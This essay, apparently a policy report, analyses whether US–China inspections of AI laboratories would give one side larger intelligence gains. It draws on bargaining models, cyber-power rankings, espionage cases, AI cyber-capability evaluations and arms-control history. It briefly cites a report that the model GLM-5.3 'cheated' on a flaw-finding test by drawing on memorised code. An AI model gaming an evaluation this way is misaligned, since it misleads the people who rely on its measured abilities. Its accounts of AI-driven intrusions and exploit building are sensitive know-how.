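A state can compensate for unequal temptations only if there are benefits to divide. In the model, A can offer B any share, from nothing to everything. The benefits of an AI agreement may be harder to divide, because two states cannot easily share first place. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, calls the analogy between AI and arms control "methodological, not strategic" because some nuclear agreements rested partly on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. An AI race that might give one state a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

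Such prizes may be divisible after all. A political scientist argues in a 2024 blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, that any good important enough to fight over can be divided. Even if a monopoly can't be shared, the states could presumably trade other things alongside the inspections. But *Side Payments in World Politics* makes the general point that compensation between states works only if they can make binding agreements. A promise of future benefits to the more exposed state would be worth little if its rival could withdraw them once it had learned enough from the inspections.

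Each state also has to know roughly how tempted the other is to break the agreement. In the model, everything except the decision to arm is common knowledge, including how much better A would do in a conflict after inspecting B. In reality, governments closely guard what their intelligence services can do. If B believes that A's best alternative is worth 6 when it is really worth 7.5, B may sign a treaty that A intends to exploit. If B overestimates that value instead, it will turn down a deal that would have held.

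Asking A what its hackers can do would not settle the matter. A has reason to exaggerate, because a state with a better alternative to a deal can demand a larger share, but it also has reason to sound harmless if it wants access to B's laboratories. A could prove its claim by demonstrating its hackers' abilities, but that would help B defend itself.

The figures would also change over time. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the values of conflict change only when a state opens, closes or arms. But A's gain from old findings could grow as B's models became more valuable, so a treaty might start with the figures in the first row of the table and end up with those in the last. If B foresees this, it may refuse to sign even while the sum is still below 10.

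### Do states refuse deals that help a rival more?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B accepts 40% because that is more than it could get otherwise, and it doesn't mind that A gets 60%. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether real states care only whether a deal leaves them better off (absolute gains) or also whether their rival gets more (relative gains).

Joseph Grieco made the best-known case for relative gains in 1988, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. With no world government to protect them, he argued, states have to worry that today's partner will be tomorrow's enemy. A state will therefore turn down or leave an arrangement that benefits it greatly if it expects its partners to benefit more. Grieco expressed this as a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out and criticises. In plain words, it is

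**value of a deal = own gain − s × (rival's gain − own gain)**

where *s* is the state's sensitivity to gaps. If *s* is zero, only the state's own gain counts.

Under the formula, unequal exploitation gains can lead B to refuse a deal. In the first row of the table, the best split B can hope for is 6 for A and 4 for B. Compared with conflict, A gains 2 and B gains 1, so B values the deal at 1 − *s* and will refuse it if its sensitivity *s* is above 1. In the second row, a split of 5.5 and 4.5 gives each side a gain of 1.5, so B will accept however sensitive it is. The two rows have the same sum and are equally workable in Coe and Vaynman's model, but a government that cares enough about relative gains would accept only the one with equal exploitation gains.

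Lieshout objected that Grieco's formula does not always match Grieco's own claims. Grieco says a state should refuse a deal if it gains 25 and its partner gains 60. But if the state's sensitivity to the gap is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which means it should accept. More importantly, Lieshout argued that Grieco neglected what happens without the deal. A state may hate that an ally gains more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. Two governments that both feared the theft of their models by a third party might reason the same way about inspections.

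Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when only two states matter, and much less as the number of states grows. With more states, one that refuses a deal to avoid falling behind one rival may fall behind the others. Inspections between two leading AI powers would be close to the two-state case, though a third country with capable developers would make the problem less severe.

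Earlier writers had mostly traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead attributed concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face. According to the summary in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, by his 1994 article Powell had come to treat the degree of concern as something to be explained by the security environment, including the balance between attack and defence.

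Powell's approach seems the most useful for security inspections because it focuses on what a rival could do with its larger gain. If A's inspectors learn how to break into B's laboratories, A can use that knowledge against B, so B has good reason to care about the gap. But the model already includes this danger in A's best alternative, which is why the figure rises from 4 to 6. Adding a large sensitivity to gaps would partly count the same danger twice.

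B would still have some concern, because A could use a larger share of the deal's benefits in contests that the treaty doesn't cover, such as military competition. The model doesn't account for this. Lieshout argues that differences in capability make states less sensitive to unequal gains, which suggests that an unequal treaty would most bother close competitors, the states most likely to want one another's laboratories inspected.

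## Who would gain more, the United States or China?

Inspections would probably give China more opportunity to steal technology and the United States more opportunity to uncover hidden activity. American developers keep their best weights secret, while many Chinese developers let anyone download theirs, so Chinese inspectors would get closer to more that is worth stealing. American inspectors would see things that Beijing has other reasons to hide, such as how many restricted chips a company owns, how it got them and whether it works for the army. The two states' hackers seem too close in skill to rank confidently from public evidence. China has probably done better at human intelligence, largely because American officers find it so hard to operate there.

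### Rankings of cyber power

The best-known comparison is *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, published in 2021 by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. It compared 15 countries in seven categories, including intelligence, defence, offensive capability and the strength of the digital economy. It put the United States alone in the top tier, and China in the second tier with Russia and five others. The IISS expected the American lead to last until at least 2030, with help from allies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace*.

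Much of that lead has little to do with breaking into an AI laboratory. Greg Austin, a co-author, attributed it mainly to the relative standing of the two digital economies, in remarks carried by TRT World. OODA Loop, a security news site, pointed out that poor security at home also lowered China's standing. But weak defences make Chinese developers easier to steal from without holding back Chinese hackers abroad. The IISS was more tentative about offence alone. AMU, the American Military University's news site, quotes its view that the American capability is "probably more developed" than any other but that its full potential remains largely undemonstrated.

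Harvard's Belfer Center has an index that combines measures of what states can do with measures of what they are trying to do. The Economist's *Digital Dominance* (2020) reported that the index ranked the United States first, with China not far behind, and the 2022 edition kept the same order. The index also counts domestic surveillance and influence over international rules, so it is no closer to measuring how well a state could exploit what it finds. A 2021 Carnegie Endowment commentary warned against taking comfort in any snapshot ranking, because China uses its cyber capabilities for long-term aims whose effects are hard to compare.

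More recent assessments put China higher. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, which Nikita Shah wrote for CSIS after the 2026 Beijing summit, judges China by its sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy, and calls it a peer. It cites the Dutch military intelligence service, which describes China as "on an even footing" with the United States in offensive cyber operations. Shah's essay argues for a bigger American effort and says almost nothing about what American hackers can do, so it covers only one side of the comparison. The Dutch view probably deserves more weight, since the service sees secret reporting and has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing, although describing an adversary as strong seldom hurts an intelligence service's budget.

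### What each side's hackers have done

Chinese intrusions into American networks go back more than twenty years. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, lists the Titan Rain attacks on government and defence contractors, then Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. Intruders later stole federal personnel records and Equifax's data on about half of all Americans.

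Two recent campaigns are more relevant to what a state could do with inspection findings. According to CSIS, the Salt Typhoon group got so far into American telecommunications networks that two years later the United States still can't be confident it has removed them. The hackers also picked out individuals, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, from an enormous volume of stolen data. An intelligence service that can do this could probably make good use of a list of twenty administrators. The Volt Typhoon group, which Shah attributes to the Chinese military, has shown the skill a state would need to sabotage a data centre. It got into critical infrastructure and American bases overseas, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a conflict.

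These successes don't prove that China could breach a well-guarded laboratory. Lohn notes that most major past intrusions exploited poor basic security, such as default passwords and unencrypted data, which a developer at RAND's SL3 or SL4 should have fixed.

The clearest evidence of American operations comes from leaks. In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from Edward Snowden's documents, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had entered servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. They reported that the agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army and to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the company's customers. Beijing might fear that American inspectors at an AI developer would do something similar. The NSA did this without a treaty, and Huawei was probably harder to break into than most start-ups.

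China has also accused the United States of cyberattacks. In 2022 Chinese investigators blamed the NSA for hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and military research. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency, said the NSA had attacked the centre that keeps the country's official time. Both accounts included technical detail, but outsiders have had few ways to check them.

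The public record probably overstates how active China is relative to the United States. American companies and agencies publicise Chinese attacks, often in detail, while Chinese victims rarely publish anything without official approval. The leaked American documents are also more than a decade old. The list of known American operations may therefore be short only because the NSA hides them well.

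### Who hears first about a software flaw

Learning which products guard the weights helps an inspector's intelligence service only if it can find a flaw in one of them. Chinese law gives the state a steady supply of such flaws. Since September 2021, companies that provide software or network equipment in China have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Nobody may publish the details before a fix is ready, or pass them to foreigners other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Cary and Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including the MSS. Chinese spies may therefore learn about a flaw while nearly every user is still exposed to it.

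The authorities take the rule seriously. In late 2021, engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for failing to report the flaw promptly to the government.

American companies have no comparable duty to tell the government. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that government agencies already know about. Officials from intelligence, defence and civilian departments weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret for spying against the danger to everyone who uses the product. Under rules published in 2017, the government should disclose flaws in most cases, with exceptions such as when it obtained the flaw under a confidentiality agreement. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not reveal how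 many it kept secret.

The United States has kept some software flaws secret to exploit them. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before its attack code, EternalBlue, leaked in 2017 and other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack. The United States also buys flaws on a private market, though CSIS describes its supply chain as rigid compared with China's mix of universities, competitions and private flaw hunters.

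China probably has the better system for collecting flaws that other people find. But nobody outside the two governments knows how many flaws either holds, or in which products, so outsiders can't tell whether China also has the better stockpile.

AI could make the Chinese system more productive. Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, published a list of flaws found by its model GLM-5.3 and said that all of them were already public. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Z.ai then took the list down and announced that future findings would appear through state databases. Lohn says that AI companies such as Anthropic hold a backlog of thousands of unfixed flaws, which makes the companies attractive targets in their own right. For Chinese inspectors, learning where an American developer keeps such a list would be at least as useful as learning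 where it keeps the weights.

### Spies and insiders

Between late 2010 and the end of 2012, China dismantled the CIA's network of sources in the country. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that the authorities had killed at least a dozen of the sources and imprisoned others, 18 to 20 people in all. Some American investigators suspected a traitor, and others thought Chinese hackers had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to give secrets to China and received 19 years in prison, but his case did not publicly settle how China had identified the sources.

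The CIA has been trying to rebuild, and William Burns, then its director, said in 2023 that it had made progress. The agency has since advertised openly, with instructions in Mandarin for contacting it safely (2024), videos aimed at discontented officials (May 2025) and another for military officers (February 2026). This is what one would expect of a service whose officers struggle to meet anyone privately in cities full of cameras, but advertising is cheap, so it does not prove that other methods have failed. The number of people who have replied is secret.

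China has more ways to reach people in the United States. Lohn describes rewards, such as the Thousand Talents programme for scientists, and coercion, through an operation called Fox Hunt. Christopher Wray, as FBI director, said that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case about every 12 hours, and Arnold (2025) repeats the figure in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. The figure counts investigations rather than confirmed spies, and it must partly reflect how hard the FBI was looking.

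The most detailed case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In 2022 and 2023 he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also building a company in China at the time, and while he was there a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Nothing made public shows that an intelligence officer recruited him, so the case is better evidence of weak internal controls than of Chinese tradecraft.

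The aviation industry provides better evidence of tradecraft. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university, paid his expenses, and then began asking him for technical information. GE worked with the FBI, which had Xu arrested in Belgium, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. An inspection that showed which engineers at an AI company could answer such questions would save an officer like Xu some of the preparation.

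Inspections might teach the American side more about the other side's staff than they teach the Chinese side. Many employees of American AI companies list their jobs online, speak at conferences and can meet strangers without the police noticing. Chinese intelligence can therefore already learn a lot about them, although LinkedIn profiles don't show who has permission to copy the weights. The CIA presumably starts with less information about the staff of a Chinese laboratory, so its chance of success without the findings, a term in the exploitation gain formula, is lower.

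It would also find the information harder to use. A CIA officer who knows whom to approach must still reach that person inside China or wait for them to travel abroad. *The Information* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was holding some employees' passports, so that trip may never happen. American inspectors might therefore learn more, but Chinese recruiters could more easily act on what they learned. Which effect is larger depends on how well the CIA has recovered, which outsiders can't tell.

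### How AI changes the balance

American companies have the strongest AI models for hacking, but they are only months ahead. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind. In earlier tests, of models from most of 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

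The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model just under seven months older. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and none has active defenders. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, the February model that GLM-5.2 had matched on AISI's short tasks.

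None of this measured how quickly Chinese developers would match two much stronger American models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A joint test later in July suggested that the gap to the newest American systems was considerable. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It did complete the attack once in ten attempts, though, which no open-weight model in AISI's earlier test had done. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that would let a hacker run any program on the victim's machine, while Kimi K3 did not manage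 this with any of them.

One possible explanation is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that, if he is right, Moonshot's model would have missed the hacking skills because Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks. This fits the scores, but nobody has tested it directly.

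GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai judged it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security company Irregular then tested it on 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. American models had begun to show similar progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in public code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, so scores on familiar software may overstate its ability.

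Later results disagree, partly because the testers chose different opponents:

| Tester | Chinese model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, research group | GLM-5.3 | Earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Vals, evaluation company | A DeepSeek model | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model | 73% of goals against 81% |
| A Security, Israeli company | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI | Found the most flaws, 93% per run |

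The Epoch estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Vals figures come from Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a *Wired* story. Vals found a wider gap in its harder scenario, where the models had to use one company's network to get into another's. OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals there and DeepSeek's reached 21. The A Security result, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, is less surprising than it sounds, because the test left out Anthropic's models. It also used small, purpose-built web applications with planted flaws. About half a year is still a reasonable estimate of the overall gap. The gap may grow, since Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that tighter rules on renting chips and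 new defences against distillation could push Chinese models in general up to nine months behind.

A country's lead in AI products does not necessarily give its spy agencies the same lead. An American service might have access to models without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, and Anthropic bars Chinese firms from Mythos Preview, but Chinese operators can use American models too. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who made Anthropic's models run a series of real intrusions by giving separate tasks to about twenty of the models. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try a great many. Defenders usually rely on layers of protection, none of which has to be perfect, and this works less well against an attacker that keeps probing until it finds a way through every layer. A network diagram from an inspection would help the attacker find that route faster.

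AI seems to be narrowing the gap between the two services in routine attacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A missing update used to favour a service that already had the tools to exploit it, but may soon be useful to nearly anyone. The United States still seems to lead on the hardest attacks, since Kimi K3 failed at the step that gives a hacker full control.

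American defenders also get the best models first. According to a paper reported by Mediafax, thirteen large American companies with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 120% more flaws in their software than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would predict. The effect fell to about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms from outside China, which is probably the fairer test. If AI developers improve their own defences in the same way, Chinese hackers will depend more on what inspectors find.

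### What there is to steal

Anyone can download the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so an American agent would have no need to steal them. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the practice a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own or their partners' servers and sell access to them. In the exploitation gain formula, the value of the target is therefore close to zero for the weights of many Chinese models and high for those of the best American ones.

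Some Chinese models, however, may never be published, and the weights of the others are secret until release, as GLM-5.3's were for at least two weeks. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China might well have very good private systems, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. Published models also don't include the data or most of the failed experiments used to develop them. American developers would still learn something from these, especially about training with few chips, but probably not enough to gain as much as China would.

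Chinese developers are about six months behind American ones, so stealing a single American model might save them about that much time, and the model would soon start to look old. If they also stole the training methods, they could stay closer to the frontier for longer. Lohn points out that this kind of know-how is becoming easier to steal because companies are writing down what their engineers know so that AI agents can use it.

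China would also need enough chips to use what it stole. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. 80,000 Hours gives sixteen to one. The two sources may be counting different things, but either ratio would limit how widely China could run a large stolen model. A few hundred copies might still be enough for a spy agency that wanted to use the model to search for software flaws.

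China's interest in obtaining American model weights is also less certain than Washington tends to assume. Lohn thinks American companies want the most capable system at almost any price, while Chinese companies want cheap models that spread everywhere. China blocks American AI services at home and has worried that foreign models might carry hidden triggers. But Lohn thinks China's motive to obtain the weights is growing, because models such as Mythos give their owners an advantage in hacking and China can't buy access to test them.

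Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, has partly substituted for stealing weights. All three leading American developers have accused Chinese developers of it, and the House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to it. Several Chinese companies deny the accusation. If the new defences against distillation work, Chinese developers will lose a cheap way of learning from American models, and a copy of the weights will become more valuable to them. They would then have a stronger motive to steal weights under an inspection treaty than if it had been signed in 2025.

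### What Chinese developers have to hide

A Chinese company that publishes its weights can still have a great deal to lose from an American inspection. An inspector checking RAND's rule on network separation at a data centre has to look at the machines, and the make of a chip is often enough to show that American export controls forbid its sale to China.

The evidence matters because companies seem to be getting such chips. Lohn says that Chinese firms have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 systems, which the controls cover. Others have rented computing in neighbouring countries, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu delayed its releases after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. At present American officials have to piece these cases together from shipping records, informants and intercepted messages.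 If an inspector saw a chip's serial number, officials could use it to trace the chip back through each middleman to the original buyer.

Turning such a finding into harm requires no hacking. The Commerce Department can restrict what American firms sell to a company by putting it on the Entity List, as it did with Zhipu in January 2025. Prosecutors can charge smugglers, and diplomats can press the country where the chips changed hands. The United States probably has its biggest advantage in exploiting findings here, because most advanced AI chips depend on American designs or tools. But Lohn warns that the bureau that enforces the controls is short of money, so it might not be able to follow up every lead.

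The inspectors might learn as much from finding Chinese chips as from finding American ones. If a data center ran on Huawei processors, that fact and the rate at which the processors broke down would help the United States judge whether its export controls were working and where to tighten them. The Chinese government has encouraged companies to buy domestic chips even if that means shortages, and it presumably would not want the United States to see how severe those shortages are.

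Military work is another sensitive subject. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force, and a separate classified annex. If inspectors found a military project at such a company, American officials could use it to justify sanctions and might also learn about the project. American developers also work for the armed forces, but more openly. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so Chinese inspectors already know this work exists and would be looking for its details.

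Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public, and many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, according to Homeland Security News Wire. American developers have disclosed several embarrassing incidents in 2026, some of them late. Chinese laboratories are open about their models but reveal little about their security, while the leading American ones are closer to the reverse.

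China could also use findings to put economic pressure on the United States, although it has fewer options. Arnold cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that American data centres depend on Chinese parts that have no good substitute. An inspector who noted those parts would help Beijing decide which exports to restrict in a dispute. He would also help Chinese hackers, since components are easiest to tamper with at the factory.

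Both sides would have reason to worry about sabotage. The United States is ahead, so it might gain more from slowing Chinese developers down than from copying them. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so it would lose a larger share of its total if a big cluster failed. Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, wrote in September 2026 that American models could "weaponize" software flaws against China's critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). But China has practised this kind of operation through Volt Typhoon, and it could use sabotage to hold back a leader it couldn't overtake. The Gladstone report claims that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse an American data centre. If that is roughly right, it is harder to find the weak point than to pay for the attack, and inspectors are well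 placed to find it.

### The balance for each type of gain

The table gives a judgement for each type of gain, assuming both sides carry out the same inspections under the same rules.

| Type of gain | Who probably gains more | Confidence | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of weights | China | Fairly high | China holds much better models in secret, or already has the American weights |
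| Training methods and lists of unfixed flaws | China | Moderate | Chinese developers know more about training cheaply than they publish |
| Recruited insiders | Unclear | Low | |
| Sabotage | Unclear | Low | |
| Evidence for sanctions and export controls | United States | High | Chinese companies use few restricted chips, or hide them before visits |
| Knowledge of military and state work | United States | Moderate | Developers keep such work in separate buildings |

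The rows can't be added up, because the two governments may weigh them differently. Washington might regard the loss of six months' lead as the worst possible outcome, while Beijing might worry more about revealing a list of suppliers that the United States could cut off. Each government could therefore believe that the other had gained more from the same treaty.

The first row depends most on facts that nobody outside the governments knows. According to Arnold, the Gladstone report says Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets of American developers, including weights. If so, inspections would add little to Chinese theft, and an American refusal to admit inspectors would protect much less than it seemed to. Gladstone had unusual access to people inside the industry but has published no confirmed theft of a leading model. Outsiders also don't know how far the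 NSA has got into Chinese laboratories since the Huawei operation.

Hidden Chinese models are just as hard to assess. CSIS mentions suggestions that China built something like Mythos years before Anthropic did, but gives no evidence, and it would be odd for a state with such a tool to let its companies struggle with Chrome. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American fears of a secret Chinese advantage go beyond what the evaluations support, since Chinese models have consistently trailed in them. She is probably right about the released models, but those are the only ones anybody has tested, and an intelligence service would have little reason to publish the model it uses.

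## How did earlier arms control agreements handle unequal intelligence gains?

Governments that expected a rival to gain more from inspections usually refused them and limited only the weapons they could count from outside. When they let a rival in, they kept the access narrow, gave both sides the same access, or did both. This worked for years in the INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles, the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights and the START treaties on long-range missiles. But the two sides did not always gain equally from the same access, and the United States left Open Skies partly because it thought Russia was gaining more from the flights.

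### Refusals between the wars

Britain opposed arms inspections in the early 1930s because inspectors would have found that it had very little war material. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 Admiralty memorandum warning that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which Britain could accept only because other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". He worried about France's reaction as much as an enemy's. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help France against a German attack, and France would have stopped believing that promise if it had learned how low the stocks were.

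American officials thought they would lose more than they gained from on-site inspections, because the Japanese might discover too much about the defences of the Philippines. The islands were then an American possession within reach of the Japanese navy.

Neither Britain nor France tried to design a fairer inspection. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without using inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies or newspapers would notice. For armies and air forces, France insisted on inspections, Britain refused them, and there was no agreement. The powers knew how to inspect such forces because Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War. Both the British and the French thought this had worked, but Germany had lost the war and had little choice.

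The naval treaties held back spending on large warships until the mid-1930s, but other kinds of arming continued. Britain's fear applies quite directly to AI developers. A rival that assumes a laboratory is well defended may not attempt a break-in, and if the laboratory is in fact badly defended, an honest inspection would remove that protection.

### The CIA asks who would learn more

In May 1951 the CIA studied the problem of unequal intelligence gains. Its *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* considered a plan under which the United States and the Soviet Union would declare all their forces and weapons, and inspectors would check the declarations in stages.

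The CIA concluded that the United States could gain more in the early stages of inspection and that the Soviet Union would probably gain more later. The Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it, so the Americans would learn a lot even from a simple count of Soviet forces. Later stages would bring inspectors closer to research, factories and new weapons, where the United States was ahead. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA expected the Soviet side to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. It expected the United States to get more of the collateral information, such as the state of the economy and how well soldiers maintained their equipment, because Soviet society was closed.

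This reasoning is much like that behind the exploitation gain formula, which subtracts what a state could have learned anyway. It also shows that the answer can change with what the inspectors look at, even when the two intelligence services stay the same.

To protect the American position, the CIA proposed that inspectors start with the least sensitive information. They would check numbers, types and sizes but not technical specifications or performance data, and they would never see sensitive research, manufacturing processes or the details of new weapons. Both countries would carry out each step at the same time, which would presumably stop either from collecting its share of the information and then withdrawing. The CIA accepted that these limits would also deny the United States some intelligence.

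The United States had little confidence in its own scheme for inspection in stages. The CIA was convinced that the Soviet Union would act in bad faith, and thought it would be extremely hard to stop Soviet inspectors from learning in one stage what the United States meant to withhold until the next. In 1959 the Soviet Union proposed a similar sequence, with inspection increasing as disarmament advanced, so that inspectors would not see its military sites while the other side was still fully armed. Neither proposal was put into practice.

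### Three inspections or seven

The two governments later bargained over how many inspections to allow. They wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground test from a natural tremor, so the United States asked to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that the United States had reduced its request from between twelve and twenty visits a year to between eight and ten, and had hoped the Soviet Union would raise its offer of two or three. Khrushchev thought an American ambassador had already offered two to four, which the ambassador denied. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three visits and the United States was asking for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from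 a technical expert.

The Soviets were also deciding how much spying they could accept. Ambassador Thompson reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to a State Department history. A 1963 American paper, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, likewise concluded that the main Soviet worry was military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets for a strike on Soviet forces. The inspections would probably have added less than Khrushchev feared, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960.

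Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might come from near a secret defence installation. He also promised not to use the inspections to seek other information about the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev had no way to check whether he kept this promise.

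A hypothetical example shows what the two sides were bargaining over. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and the inspectors pick sites at random. Three visits would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits about a 31% chance. The four extra visits roughly double the chance of detecting a secret test, but they more than double the number of places that foreign inspectors see. A quota on visits therefore reduces verification and spying together.

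In April 1963 the Americans and the British suggested a total of about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. This was close to the midpoint between the two sides' positions, but it failed. By July Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three inspections, and told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that he would not accept any, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but still allowed underground tests.

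### One factory gate in each country

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not monitor the ban, because crews could drive the missiles to new locations at night. The United States had therefore demanded inspections anywhere at any time in the early 1980s.

Coe and Vaynman note that Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and be blamed for refusing. This became dangerous when Moscow showed signs of agreeing. In 1987, the head of the Soviet delegation said that the American plan would allow inspectors only as far as the factory gates, and that his side wanted them to go inside as well.

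American officials now had to think seriously about Soviet inspectors in American factories, near stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. Someone pointed out that the terms would let the Soviets inspect the Kellogg's plant that made Fruit Loops, and "Fruit Loops" became a nickname for the proposal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. Washington dropped the demand because it feared losing its own secrets, and in the last weeks of negotiations it was still trying to keep some American sites off the list.

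The treaty instead let inspectors visit agreed sites and keep a permanent watch at the gates of one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in the Urals and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked alike from outside. Opening every canister to tell them apart would have shown the Americans far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would tolerate.

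But the second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed CargoScan, an X-ray device that measured the second stage through the closed canister. If the dimensions matched the SS-25, the missile could leave, and the inspectors learned little else about it. The engineers explained the device to their Soviet counterparts in technical detail, which gave the Soviet side what *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls demonstrable control. The Soviet side later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

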